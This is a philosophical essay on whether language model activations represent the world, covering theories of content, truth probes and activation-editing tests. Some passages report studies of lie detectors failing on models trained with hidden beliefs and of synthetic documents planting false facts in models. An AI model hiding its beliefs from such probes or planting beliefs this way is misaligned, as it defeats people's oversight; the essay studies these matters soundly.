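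Images don't solve the distality problem by themselves, because the pixels screen off the flood from the activation, just as the report did. Suppose a photograph matches the fact 99% of the time and the activation matches the photograph 95% of the time. The activation then matches the fact about 94% of the time. It carries about 0.68 bits about the flood, up from 0.42, but slightly more about the photograph, 0.71 bits.

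Several independent sources make a bigger difference. Suppose the model receives a news report, a photograph and a river gauge reading. For simplicity, assume that each correctly indicates whether there is a flood 90% of the time, with independent errors, and that the activation matches the majority of them 95% of the time. The majority is right about 97% of the time, so the activation is right about 92% of the time. The activation matches any one source less often, about 87% of the time, because no single source screens off the flood from the activation.

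This gives a numerical version of Dretske's point about detecting a snake in more than one way. Roche and Sober's theorem still applies, because the condition that at least two of the three sources indicate a flood does screen off the flood, and it matches the activation 95% of the time. (On Usher's account, the activation has no content, because this condition ties with the condition that all three sources indicate a flood, which triggers the activation just as reliably.) But *at least two of these three sources indicate a flood* is an odd thing for a state to represent, and it would have to change whenever the model consulted a fourth source. The choice between this condition and the flood looks much like the choice between a snake and a list of the sights, sounds and smells that a rat associates with snakes.

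Three independent news reports would have given the same figures, so the improvement doesn't depend on having an image. Tools help mainly because they give a model easy access to more sources. A model that doubts a news story can look up the gauge, and the reading may be only a few minutes old, whereas training text stops at a certain date. A gauge reading can also reach the model without depending on what anyone believes.

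Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for states to refer to things in the world. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this connects one internal representation to another and doesn't explain how the sensory representation is connected to the world. On their view, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of carrying it. They argue that training on text can be enough to meet both conditions without images.

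To show that images aren't sufficient, they discuss CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. They see no clear pressure in this training for CLIP to track the world beyond what the matching requires. Other systems, such as Flamingo, attach an image encoder to a language model whose weights stay frozen. On this view, the language model's states keep any reference to things they already had, but the encoder adds nothing to it.

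Giving a language model a robotic body doesn't automatically connect its states to the world either. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but nobody trains the model further on whether the robot succeeds. RT-2's developers did train it to control a robot, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this sort of training could strengthen the connection between a model's states and the objects it handles.

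Their argument that images aren't necessary depends on the claim about function. One can reject that claim and still accept that a link between a word's vector and a picture's vector doesn't by itself connect either of them to the world. But a shared state can respond to the same object through two channels. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both text about the bridge and pictures of it, so its content can't be *the text mentions the bridge*. The remaining candidates are the bridge itself and the disjunctive content *text or a picture of the bridge*.

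### What Othello can show

Different sequences of Othello moves can lead to the same position, and a single linear probe works for nearly all of these sequences. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT has states that stay the same across different texts, as constancy requires.

This doesn't settle whether those states are about the text or the world. In terms of the flood example, the report is always right, so an activation that matches what the report implies matches the fact equally well. It is also unclear what would count as the world here. A program can generate legal games without a physical board or discs, and the position then follows from the moves and the rules rather than being a distant cause of the whole list of moves.

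Goldstein and Levinstein make the related point that the rules of Othello are essentially a language in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't, so modelling them may not show that a network can model physical processes. Coelho Mollo and Millière also treat games as a special case, because games have a fixed set of objects and exact rules for what counts as success. They expect text prediction alone to produce states about the world only in such limited domains.

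Goldstein and Levinstein report that Othello-GPT can model the permissible moves even on impossible boards, which no legal opening sequence could produce. This gives some support to the view that its activations are about the board rather than the moves, because an arrangement of discs fits the network's states in such a case, but no legal list of moves does. The result isn't decisive, because one could still hold that the state for each square represents that the moves so far leave that disc "mine", and that the states are false when taken together.

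A better test would use games on a real board, with a scorekeeper who occasionally writes down the wrong square but still produces a legal list of moves. Othello-GPT would compute the position that follows from the list, so its activations would match that position and not the discs on the board. If the network also received lists from two other scorekeepers, it could learn to follow the majority, and its activations would then match the discs more often than they matched any one list.

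## How an activation could be wrong

When a scorekeeper writes down the wrong square for a move, Othello-GPT's activations are false if they represent the discs on the actual board, but true if they represent the position that follows from the recorded moves.

A theory of content therefore also determines when a state is in error, and some theories rule out error entirely. Roche and Sober allow that a theory might imply that a few kinds of belief are never false. But a theory that makes false belief impossible is wrong, because people often have false beliefs.

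### Fodor's argument

Suppose that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, and that both dogs and distant foxes reliably cause a certain state. The state then means dog-or-distant-fox, which is true of a distant fox. The same is true of anything else that reliably causes the state, so none of these causes can produce an error.

This is the disjunction problem again, which Jerry Fodor did the most to make famous. He accepted that a symbol could mean A-or-B. In a 1987 passage that Roche and Sober quote, he argued that a theory must distinguish such a symbol from one that means only A but is sometimes used falsely because of a B. As and Bs cause both symbols, so a list of causes can't distinguish them.

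The problem also arises when nobody has made an error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone asks what kind of animal is named Fido, and the question makes you think of dogs. You haven't mistaken the question for a dog, but we still need to explain why the question isn't part of what your thought means. Prompts to a language model contain many such causes. A riddle about dogs, a request for a poem about dogs and the sentence "There are no dogs here" might all trigger a dog feature.

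To explain how a state can be wrong, Dretske proposed that its content is fixed during a learning period, after which other things can cause the state by mistake. Usher instead identified the content with the state's most reliable trigger, so less reliable triggers produce errors.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed another solution in 1987 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, refined it in a 1990 essay. Distant foxes cause the dog state only because they look like dogs, and dogs cause it. If dogs stopped causing the state, distant foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped, perhaps because you bought better glasses. Roughly, a state means dog if dogs cause it as a matter of law and every other cause's connection with it depends on this law, while the law doesn't depend on those connections.

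This also answers the question about Fido, who causes the state only because the state is already connected with dogs. Unlike in theories based on probabilities, the frequency of each cause doesn't matter, so foxes could cause most occurrences of the state without becoming part of its content.

We could try to test such dependences experimentally in a neural network. Take feature D from the earlier example, which fires on 90% of dog passages and 40% of wolf passages. If wolves activate it more weakly, we can raise its firing threshold until only dogs trigger it. Breaking its connection with dogs is harder. If we damage whatever detects fur, barking and tails, wolves will probably stop triggering D too, as Fodor's theory requires. But if we instead add a rule that switches D off whenever a passage contains the word "dog", wolves will still trigger it. Fodor's theory gives the right result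 only if the damage, and not the added rule, is the relevant way to break the connection. This choice is hard to justify without assuming that D means dog.

Fodor thought the debate could be restricted to hypothetical cases in which his conditions hold, but *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that it can't. If the paper is right, anyone who applies the theory to language models has to show that real activations satisfy those conditions.

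For a text-only model, asymmetric dependence seems to assign the wrong content to D, an activation meant to represent dogs. Dogs affect D only through text, so if D stopped responding to text about dogs, dogs would no longer cause it at all. But if people stopped writing about dogs, the sentence "The dog barked" would still trigger D whenever someone typed it. The connection between dogs and D therefore depends on the connection between text and D, but not the reverse. Asymmetric dependence then implies that D represents text about dogs rather than dogs.

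One could reply that D responds to the word "dog" only because dogs led people to write the text about them in the training corpus, without which D would never have developed. But this dependence is historical, and Fodor's theory concerns how the connections depend on one another now. Fodor had a good reason for this restriction, because a child may learn about tigers entirely from pictures, and a theory shouldn't imply that the child's thoughts are about pictures.

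### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories like Usher's can't account for some systematic errors. Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that has evolved to look like a honeybee, so predators that avoid bees avoid droneflies as well. Suppose that each insect triggers a certain state in a predator with probability 0.6, and that droneflies make up 60% of these insects. If nothing else triggers the state, then by Bayes' theorem

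P(bee | state) = (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.4

The state seems to mean bee, because it makes the predator leave the insect alone. If it does, it is wrong 60% of the times it occurs. But droneflies trigger it just as reliably as bees do, so bees aren't its best trigger, and on Usher's account it doesn't represent bees.

The problem doesn't depend on the high error rate. If only 10% of the insects were droneflies, the state would be right 90% of the time, but bees and droneflies would still trigger it equally reliably. Usher's account allows some states to be wrong more often than right, such as an anxious animal's alarms, provided that real danger is the best trigger. But it can't handle a perfect mimic. As droneflies become more common, looking like a bee gives less protection, so bees might even evolve a less typical appearance. Droneflies would then trigger the state more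 reliably than bees do.

A defender of the account could accept that the state represents droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián find a similar suggestion in Rupert's discussion of a female animal whose mental state determines which males she mates with. If the state correlates better with males of another species, perhaps it represents those males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that representing the wrong species would make the animal's behaviour mysterious. Droneflies are harmless food, so a predator that represented them as droneflies would have no reason to avoid them. It would also be hard to explain why Rupert's female has such a mechanism.

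Another defence is that the state represents anything that looks like a bee, and so represents both insects correctly. Artiga and Sebastián think this may be plausible for simple predators but not for people, who can think about bees as well as bee-looking things. A person could still apply the concept *bee* mostly to droneflies. The proposal also moves the content from the insect towards its appearance, which raises the distality problem again.

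I find the argument from behaviour convincing, but it relies on more than probabilities. Avoiding the insect benefits the predator only if the insect is a bee, and this seems to be why we interpret the predator's state as meaning bee. Usher wanted to explain misrepresentation without appealing to biological function, but it is hard to see how the account could use this benefit without appealing to function.

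### Misconceptions as mimics

A popular misconception in a training corpus can resemble a fact, much as a dronefly resembles a bee. If people state the misconception more often than they correct it, and in the same confident tone they use for facts, a network trained to predict text may process it much as it processes a fact. Suppose a model has a feature that fires on nearly all true sentences and also on popular misconceptions. The feature might represent that a sentence is true, in which case it is wrong about the misconceptions, or it might represent that people commonly assert the sentence, in which case it is right about them.

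An ordinary set of test sentences would hardly help us decide. Imagine 1,000 sentences, of which half are true:

| | Commonly asserted | Rarely asserted |
|---|---|---|
| True | 480 | 20 |
| False | 20 | 480 |

If a feature responded perfectly to whether people commonly assert a sentence, a researcher who used it to classify 1,000 sentences as true or false would classify 960 correctly. That 96% accuracy would look like excellent evidence that the feature represents truth. Only the other 40 sentences, where what people commonly assert differs from what is true, could show that it doesn't. A researcher who kept only uncontroversial sentences would probably remove most of those 40.

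### Probes for truth

Several groups have trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated one such experiment on LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on true and false sentences about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on a topic left out of the training. Using activations from the last layer, the best probe correctly classified about 83% of the sentences about scientific facts. But on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to 53%.

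The probes had evidently detected something that accompanies truth in simple sentences but not in their negations. They may have detected whether the words belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without a "not" in the sentence.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues had introduced to find truth without labels. It looks for a probe that gives confident probabilities to a sentence and its negation, with the two adding up to about 1. In these tests its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had usually just learned which sentences contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even a better version couldn't isolate truth. If x is a sentence and P is any property of sentences, such as being commonly believed, then

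Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

The property of being both true and commonly believed therefore passes this coherence test as easily as truth does. Labeling sentences as true or false doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers have to choose sentences whose truth is easy to establish if they want the labels to be correct. In those sentences, truth may coincide with being verifiable, socially acceptable to assert, or accepted by scientists.

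*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports better results from LLaMA-2 models. Marks and Tegmark used simple sentences about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, with separate sets of negated sentences. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, then classifies new sentences by how far their activations lie in the resulting direction. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the sentences about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

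Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were just detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, although that makes the sentence false. The correlation between a sentence's truth and the log probability the model gives it was 0.85 for the ordinary city sentences but −0.63 for their negations. They trained another set of probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These probes separated true sentences from false ones well where truth and probability were positively correlated, but did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where the correlation was negative. The activations therefore carry information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

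This doesn't distinguish truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. Their number sentences help somewhat, because hardly anyone can have written "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". A probe that classifies it correctly is therefore unlikely to be detecting how often people assert it. But the sentence follows from things people do commonly assert, so the probe may be detecting whether a sentence follows from common assertions rather than whether it is true.

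### Whether truth probes generalise

Later experiments have given mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to logical transformations of them and to question answering. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that generalisation depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. We would expect this if early layers encode whether the words belong together and later ones combine this with the negation. That explanation can't fully account for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes used activations from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model.

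*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested how well three methods, including a probe, separate true from false statements as the statements become less like the training data. It tested four families of models and concluded that their representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to that data. Rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true, so a feature that stops distinguishing true from false statements when the wording is unusual is at best an unreliable indicator of truth.

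A model may also have more than one truth feature. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. Probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another, but a probe trained on all of them together did well on every kind. The study concluded that models have some directions for truth in general and others for truth in particular domains. If so, it is a mistake to ask what "the truth feature" represents, because different directions may have different contents.

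*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses role-play as a harder test. It collected 8,916 responses from three models asked to adopt personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested were unreliable, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. When the answers come from different personas, a probe can succeed partly by detecting the persona, because a conspiracy theorist says more false things than an encyclopedist.

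It is also hard to tell whether a model represents its own assertion as false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. When prompts induced models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models with trained-in hidden beliefs, which Cooney had verified from the models' written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

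### Separating truth from popularity

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible reason why a network trained to predict text would distinguish truths from falsehoods. True statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. If a text has already contained several falsehoods, a model can predict the rest more accurately by expecting more of them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. The transformer first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line in activation space. The paper reports a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

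This mechanism could produce a feature that responds to truth, but the feature should also respond to some misconceptions. If a false claim appears mainly in otherwise accurate textbooks, it occurs alongside true claims, so the network may learn to treat it as one of them. A false claim that appears mainly on conspiracy websites would be easier to distinguish, however often people repeat it. The feature might therefore track something like what reliable sources tend to assert, which is not exactly truth or popularity.

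Repeated claims can also affect what a model treats as true even when nobody sincerely asserts them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents that state invented facts. Adding a prominent notice that a document was false did not make the models less likely to treat its contents as true, except where the facts were egregiously implausible. This doesn't settle what any feature represents. If a feature represents truth, the extra training has caused it to misrepresent some false claims as true, and a theory of content must explain why this is an error instead of the feature now representing something else.

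A better experiment would use all four groups in the table of 1,000 sentences, in roughly equal numbers. Researchers could train a probe on popular truths and unpopular falsehoods, then test it on the other two groups. If it classified obscure truths as true and popular misconceptions as false, popularity couldn't explain its success. They would need to check separately that the model had enough information to work out which sentences were true, because a model can't be expected to reject a misconception if it has never encountered the correction.

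*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) comes close to running half of this experiment. It trains probes on the activations of Qwen2-7B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes' performance fell by only 7.2% when they were tested on different questions with reworded answers, so popularity alone is a poor explanation. But the rewording only added phrases such as "To be precise" before otherwise unchanged answers. If correct answers to these questions tend to be more cautious, the probes could still be detecting caution. They might even have learned to treat popular answers as wrong, since popular answers to these questions often are. Testing the same probes on ordinary facts, where the popular answer is usually right, would help rule this out.

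Such experiments can only use misconceptions that researchers already recognise. If everybody is wrong about something, the researchers will label it incorrectly. They could avoid this by training a model only on text from before a scientific discovery, then testing it on sentences that the discovery showed to be true or false. The model would have to be able to infer the answer from evidence in the older text, which limits the test to discoveries that people could have made sooner.

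Comparing models with one another is less promising. According to Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024), the activations of different models become more alike as the models improve, because the models are all approximating the same reality. Landau and Keren reply in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that measures of similarity between models can't solve the disjunction problem, because they don't distinguish correct representation from error. For example, two models trained on the same misconceptions may well agree about them.

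### Editing an activation to correct it

Harding offers a test for error that applies to single activations. In the earlier example, BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation so that the outputs of part-of-speech probes move towards *noun*, then lets BERT finish its computation. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation misrepresented the word. If not, misrepresentation in that component doesn't explain the mistake.

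More exactly, let h be the activation, a(h) the edited activation, p the correct distribution over the labels, and g(h) a probe's prediction. The edit must satisfy

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the word is certainly a noun, this is the same as the probe's cross-entropy loss, so raising the probability of *noun* from 0.2 to 0.9 would reduce it from 2.3 bits to 0.15. The inequality has to hold for every successful probe that is a plausible proxy for how the later layers decode the property. Probes for other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before, since otherwise BERT might improve because the edit had changed, say, how it parsed the sentence.

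The requirement that probes resemble the later layers matters because a probe can extract the truth from a state that is wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's opinions. Likewise, a probe might give the right answer by reversing how the rest of the network interprets an activation.

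Harding also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. If a component's activations carry no information about parts of speech, none of them can misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. So the test applies only after we have found that the whole pattern of activations carries information about the property.

Marks and Tegmark ran a related experiment, though not to correct mistakes. They asked LLaMA-2 models to label Spanish translations as true or false, and shifted the activations along a direction that a probe had found. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false sentences true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found from city sentences and their negations scored 0.85 for making false sentences seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. But a direction that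 distinguished likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although probes for likely text are poor at classifying truth in general. An edit can therefore change a model's judgement of truth without shifting activations along a direction that represents truth.

### What the test assumes

The researcher starts Harding's test by supplying a property and its correct labels. Suppose a model endorses the misconception that people use only 10% of their brains. We edit an activation until a truth probe classifies the claim as false, and the model then rejects the claim. By Harding's criterion, the original activation misrepresented the claim's truth.

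But suppose the activation represented that people commonly assert the sentence, and later layers used this as a guide to truth. The activation would then have been correct before the edit and false afterwards, yet the model's answer would have improved in just the same way. If we had chosen popularity as the property, the correct label would have been "commonly asserted", and the activation would have had no error to correct. Similarly, editing the predator's state so that it ate more droneflies would correct an error only if the state represented bees rather than bee-looking things.

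The test also depends on how we score outputs. Rejecting the misconception improves the output if we score answers for accuracy, but may make it worse if we score how well the model predicts ordinary web text, as pretraining does, because many texts repeat the misconception. The activation would then count as misrepresenting truth on the first measure but not on the second.

Harding aims to make widely accepted conditions on representation testable without committing to a particular theory of content, and these points aren't objections to that aim. They do mean that the test alone can't establish that an activation represents truth. An informational theory has to explain why truth is the right property, and by Roche and Sober's theorem, none of the standard probabilistic theories solves both this kind of problem and the distality problem.

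The test can still help us compare explanations. If the activation represents truth, the model endorses the misconception because the activation is wrong. If it represents popularity, the activation is right, and the mistake comes from later layers that treat popular claims as true. To choose between them, we need to know how later layers use the activation in other tasks, including ones where popularity matters and truth doesn't, such as predicting which answer most people would give.

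## Whether the model uses the information

Usher's account doesn't mention how a system uses its states, so it can count states as representations when they aren't. Suppose that a heavy workload heats a computer chip more reliably than anything else does, and that no other state of the chip is a better sign of a heavy workload. By Usher's conditions, the heat represents a heavy workload, and if a broken fan heats the chip when the workload is light, the heat misrepresents the workload. Usher was writing about concepts, but restricting the account to concepts doesn't explain why concepts represent things and the heat of a chip doesn't.

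### Why carrying information isn't enough

Artiga and Sebastián think this problem affects all purely informational theories. A theory of representation should explain why a state in the visual cortex represents a vertical line and not a circle. It should also explain why the state represents anything at all, and they argue that informational theories don't address this. They compare these theories to a theory of consciousness that explains why someone sees blue and not red, but not why seeing a colour feels like anything.

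Artiga and Sebastián doubt that future work could fill the gap using only information, because every state that has causes and effects carries information about them. A property that common can't separate representations from everything else.

The same is true inside a language model. Someone who writes "colour" probably doesn't live in the United States, so the activations at that word carry a little information about the voltage of the writer's wall sockets. A good enough probe could extract this information, but it would be strange to conclude that the model represents the voltage whenever it processes British spelling.

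The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further in their 2012 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*. They hold that covariation isn't content, and that naturalistic theories of content fail because of what they call the hard problem of content. They argue that the states in these theories never do anything in virtue of being representations. William Ramsey has a related worry that such states may only relay causes to effects, like states in a thermostat or the immune system.

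Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, defends informational theories against all three. Hutto and Myin assert that "Bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world". Rupert replies that Dretske defined indication mathematically, so the question is whether the relation he defined helps to explain behaviour, whatever the word ordinarily suggests. Rupert also thinks that the argument from ubiquity proves too much. Electrostatic forces act everywhere and help to explain how cells transcribe DNA, but nucleic acids still have a distinctive role in biology because of the larger structure in which those forces operate.

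According to Rupert, a state that carries information likewise becomes a mental representation through its place in a larger system. The parts of the system must together explain intelligent behaviour. The state must help guide that behaviour partly by tracking the things the theory assigns as its content. And its role must depend on distinctively cognitive processes. One of Rupert's examples is backpropagation of error, the algorithm that adjusts a language model's weights in training.

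Suppose a unit in your brain becomes active when your acquaintance John appears. It helps produce your "Hi, John" and helps explain why you hand John the book he asked to borrow last week. One day it leads you to say "Hi, John" to a stranger named Tom. The content *John or Tom* would fit everything you have done so far slightly better than *John* does, but most of what the unit does makes sense only if it is about John. Rupert compares choosing *John or Tom* to overfitting in statistics, where a model fits the existing data too closely and then predicts new data badly.

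Hutto and Myin also object that content involves more than reference. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but someone who doesn't know this may want to see Phosphorus tomorrow morning and insist that Hesperus won't be out. Rupert, following Fodor, answers that the difference may lie in the vehicles, since two internal symbols can refer to the same planet but connect to different symbols. Similarly, a language model's activations at "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" could refer to the same man but have different effects on what comes next.

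This seems a good defence of informational theories, but if Rupert is right, covariation is only one ingredient of mental representation, which is an important concession to the critics. The chip's heat fails the test because it doesn't guide any intelligent behaviour concerning the workload.

### What counts as use

The common remedy is to require that the system use the information. Shea describes a family of theories on which representations are internal states that correlate with or correspond to something in the world, and that interact in internal processes to help the system perform some task.

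Mallory applies the requirement to relations between activations. Suppose a network's activations for Lisbon and Porto are closer together than its activations for Lisbon and Oslo. This difference can represent the distances between the cities only if some operation in the network uses it. Attention in a transformer can use it, because it compares activations by multiplying pairs of vectors. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress what they have processed into a single vector and have no operation for comparing their embeddings. An engineer could still measure the distances between a recurrent network's embeddings, but those distances wouldn't represent anything for the network.

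Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature z: the state carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates with the map behaves in ways related to the streets but not the ink, so for that person the map represents only the streets.

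As Yetman points out, information isn't a substance and has no causal powers of its own. The later layers of a network respond to a vector. Saying that they use its information about z means that the output depends on the vector as we would expect if the vector stood for z. We can test this without first assuming that the vector represents z, which would be circular. In Othello, for example, we can work out which moves are legal on a given board without assuming that anything represents the board. We can then check whether changing one of the network's internal states changes its moves as a change to the board would.

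### Harding's test for use

Harding proposes to take away an activation's information about a property and see whether the system does worse. In one example, BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us", and it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". The hypothesis is that BERT uses information about whether the nouns are singular or plural. The test has four steps:

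1. Train several probes for this property, and keep the successful ones that are plausible proxies for how the later layers might decode it.
2. Edit the activation so that every one of these probes becomes less certain.
3. Check that probes for other properties, such as the grammatical structure of the sentence, give nearly the same predictions as before.
4. Let BERT finish its computation from the edited activation, and compare the outputs.

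If h is the activation, a(h) the edited activation and g a probe for the property, step 2 requires that

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy. If a probe assigned *singular* a probability of 0.99 before the edit and 0.5 afterwards, the entropy of its prediction rose from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. For a probe g′ for any other property, step 3 requires that

D(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If BERT uses the information, "waves" should now lose its advantage over "wave".

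The output also has to get worse in the right way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, and after the edit it gives them 50% each. We would expect this if the model no longer had information about whether the subject was singular. If it instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit would seem to have changed the tense and left the information about singular and plural intact.

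Harding counts information as used only if removing it makes the output worse. This may be too strict. Yetman imagines someone who always holds a map the wrong way round and so reliably gets lost. This person is using the map, but wouldn't do any worse without it. Similarly, if a model treats popular claims as true, removing its information about popularity could improve its answers to questions about misconceptions. To detect this kind of use, we would have to look for any change the hypothesis predicts, including an improvement.

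### Why it is hard to change one thing

Step 3 is the hardest to carry out because the same activation carries information about many properties, so an attempt to change one can also change others. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, (2, 1). A probe for plural subjects uses the first coordinate alone. A probe for past tense adds 0.6 times the first coordinate to 0.8 times the second, which gives 2.0. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes the plural probe's only input, but it also lowers the tense probe's total from 2.0 to 0.8.

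This wouldn't happen if the two probes' directions were at right angles. But networks can encode more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and then the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

Harding distinguishes this problem from correlation between the properties themselves, because properties that vary independently in the text may still share an activation, and correlated properties may have separate activations.

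Researchers also have no complete list of properties to check. They can train probes for the ones that seem relevant, but they may overlook something the later layers depend on. As safeguards, they can compare the edit with random edits of the same size and try it on sentences in which the property shouldn't matter. If BERT also does worse on those sentences, the edit has probably disturbed something else. If no edit can change one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the activation represents.

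A test can also fail to detect that the model uses a feature. In the earlier example, features D and E both responded to passages about dogs. If we erase D, the model may answer questions about dogs just as well by relying on E. So a drop in performance is evidence that the model uses the erased feature, provided we have controlled for side effects, but if performance doesn't drop, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

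Existing methods approximate Harding's test to different degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein describe several. The simplest switches off whole units and measures the damage. Concept erasure is more selective. In one version, iterated nullspace projection, researchers train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Nonlinear probes can sometimes still recover the property afterwards, so the later layers might too. The method also increases the risk of side effects by removing as much linearly readable information as it can, when the test requires only a reduction.

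Another method replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. For instance, we could test whether GPT-3 represents a doctor as male by inserting an activation from a matching sentence about a woman. This works well when the prompts differ in only one respect, but such pairs are hard to construct outside simple grammatical cases. The method also relies on the assumption that the inserted activation represents its own prompt correctly.

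### Editing real models

The best-known experiment of this kind again involves Othello-GPT. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a row are "mine", "yours" and "empty". The player can legally move to the empty square because the new disc would trap the opponent's disc between two of the player's own. Now suppose we edit the activations so that a probe classifies the middle disc as "mine". On the edited board, the move traps nothing in that row. If no other line makes the move legal, a network that uses this board information should stop predicting it.

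Li and colleagues made edits like this after training their probes. They gave the network a list of moves, changed the activations at a chosen layer and let the change pass through the later layers. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, these edits changed the network's predictions, and it even predicted moves that were illegal in the game it had actually received.

This largely answers Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a probe might recover the moves and work out the board by itself. If the later layers didn't use what the probe had found, changing it shouldn't have made the network predict moves for a different board. The result is also stronger evidence than a drop in performance would have been, because many kinds of damage could make a network's predictions worse, but few would make them right for another board.

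Researchers have found similar effects with language. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Goldstein and Levinstein explain that we can edit the activation at "these" from plural to singular and see whether "apple" becomes more likely. They report that causal methods have identified representations of grammatical number, the grammatical subject, and factual associations.

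Steering changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers can steer the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, including abstract ones such as a feature for deceptive behaviour. Marks and Tegmark also did a kind of steering when they shifted activations along a truth direction. Such results show that later layers respond to a feature. But a strong push may move an activation well outside its normal range, and the result then shows how later layers respond to a value they would never otherwise receive.

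In 2025, two papers by researchers at Anthropic went beyond single features by producing attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs trace the intermediate steps a model takes from a particular input to its output. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary of the findings, the model plans ahead when it writes poetry, since features for possible rhyming words become active before it writes the line that leads to them. It also answers some factual questions by combining facts it has stored separately.

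Suppose we ask a model for the capital of the state that contains Chicago. It might have memorised the answer "Springfield", or it might first activate a feature for Illinois and then use that feature to find the capital. In the second case, replacing the Illinois feature with one for Texas should change the answer to Austin. An activation in the middle of such a chain has a clear use, because a later step depends on the information it supplies. But each graph explains only one output, so it takes many graphs to show that a model usually answers in this way.

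A model can sometimes use activations outside the computation that produced them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, some activations still worked when patched into another run, which suggests that later layers could use them without the original surrounding text.

### Memorised answers and narrow rules

If a model stored the right output for every input, explaining its behaviour wouldn't require representations. Yetman takes this possibility seriously because a look-up table can in principle compute any function with a finite number of inputs. Large models also have enough parameters to store an enormous table. Adding randomness doesn't make a look-up table more powerful, since any finite machine that chooses among several possible next states has a deterministic equivalent.

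But a table can't give answers for inputs that aren't in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for cases in which models succeed on inputs unlike any in their training. For example, Othello-GPT still made legal moves when its training left out a quarter of the possible games.

Another is Patel and Pavlick's 2022 experiment on colour. They gave GPT-3 sixty examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum and the test colours from another. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the space of colours, so that every name had a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same.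 The model scored 36% on these new pairs, which it could hardly have memorised.

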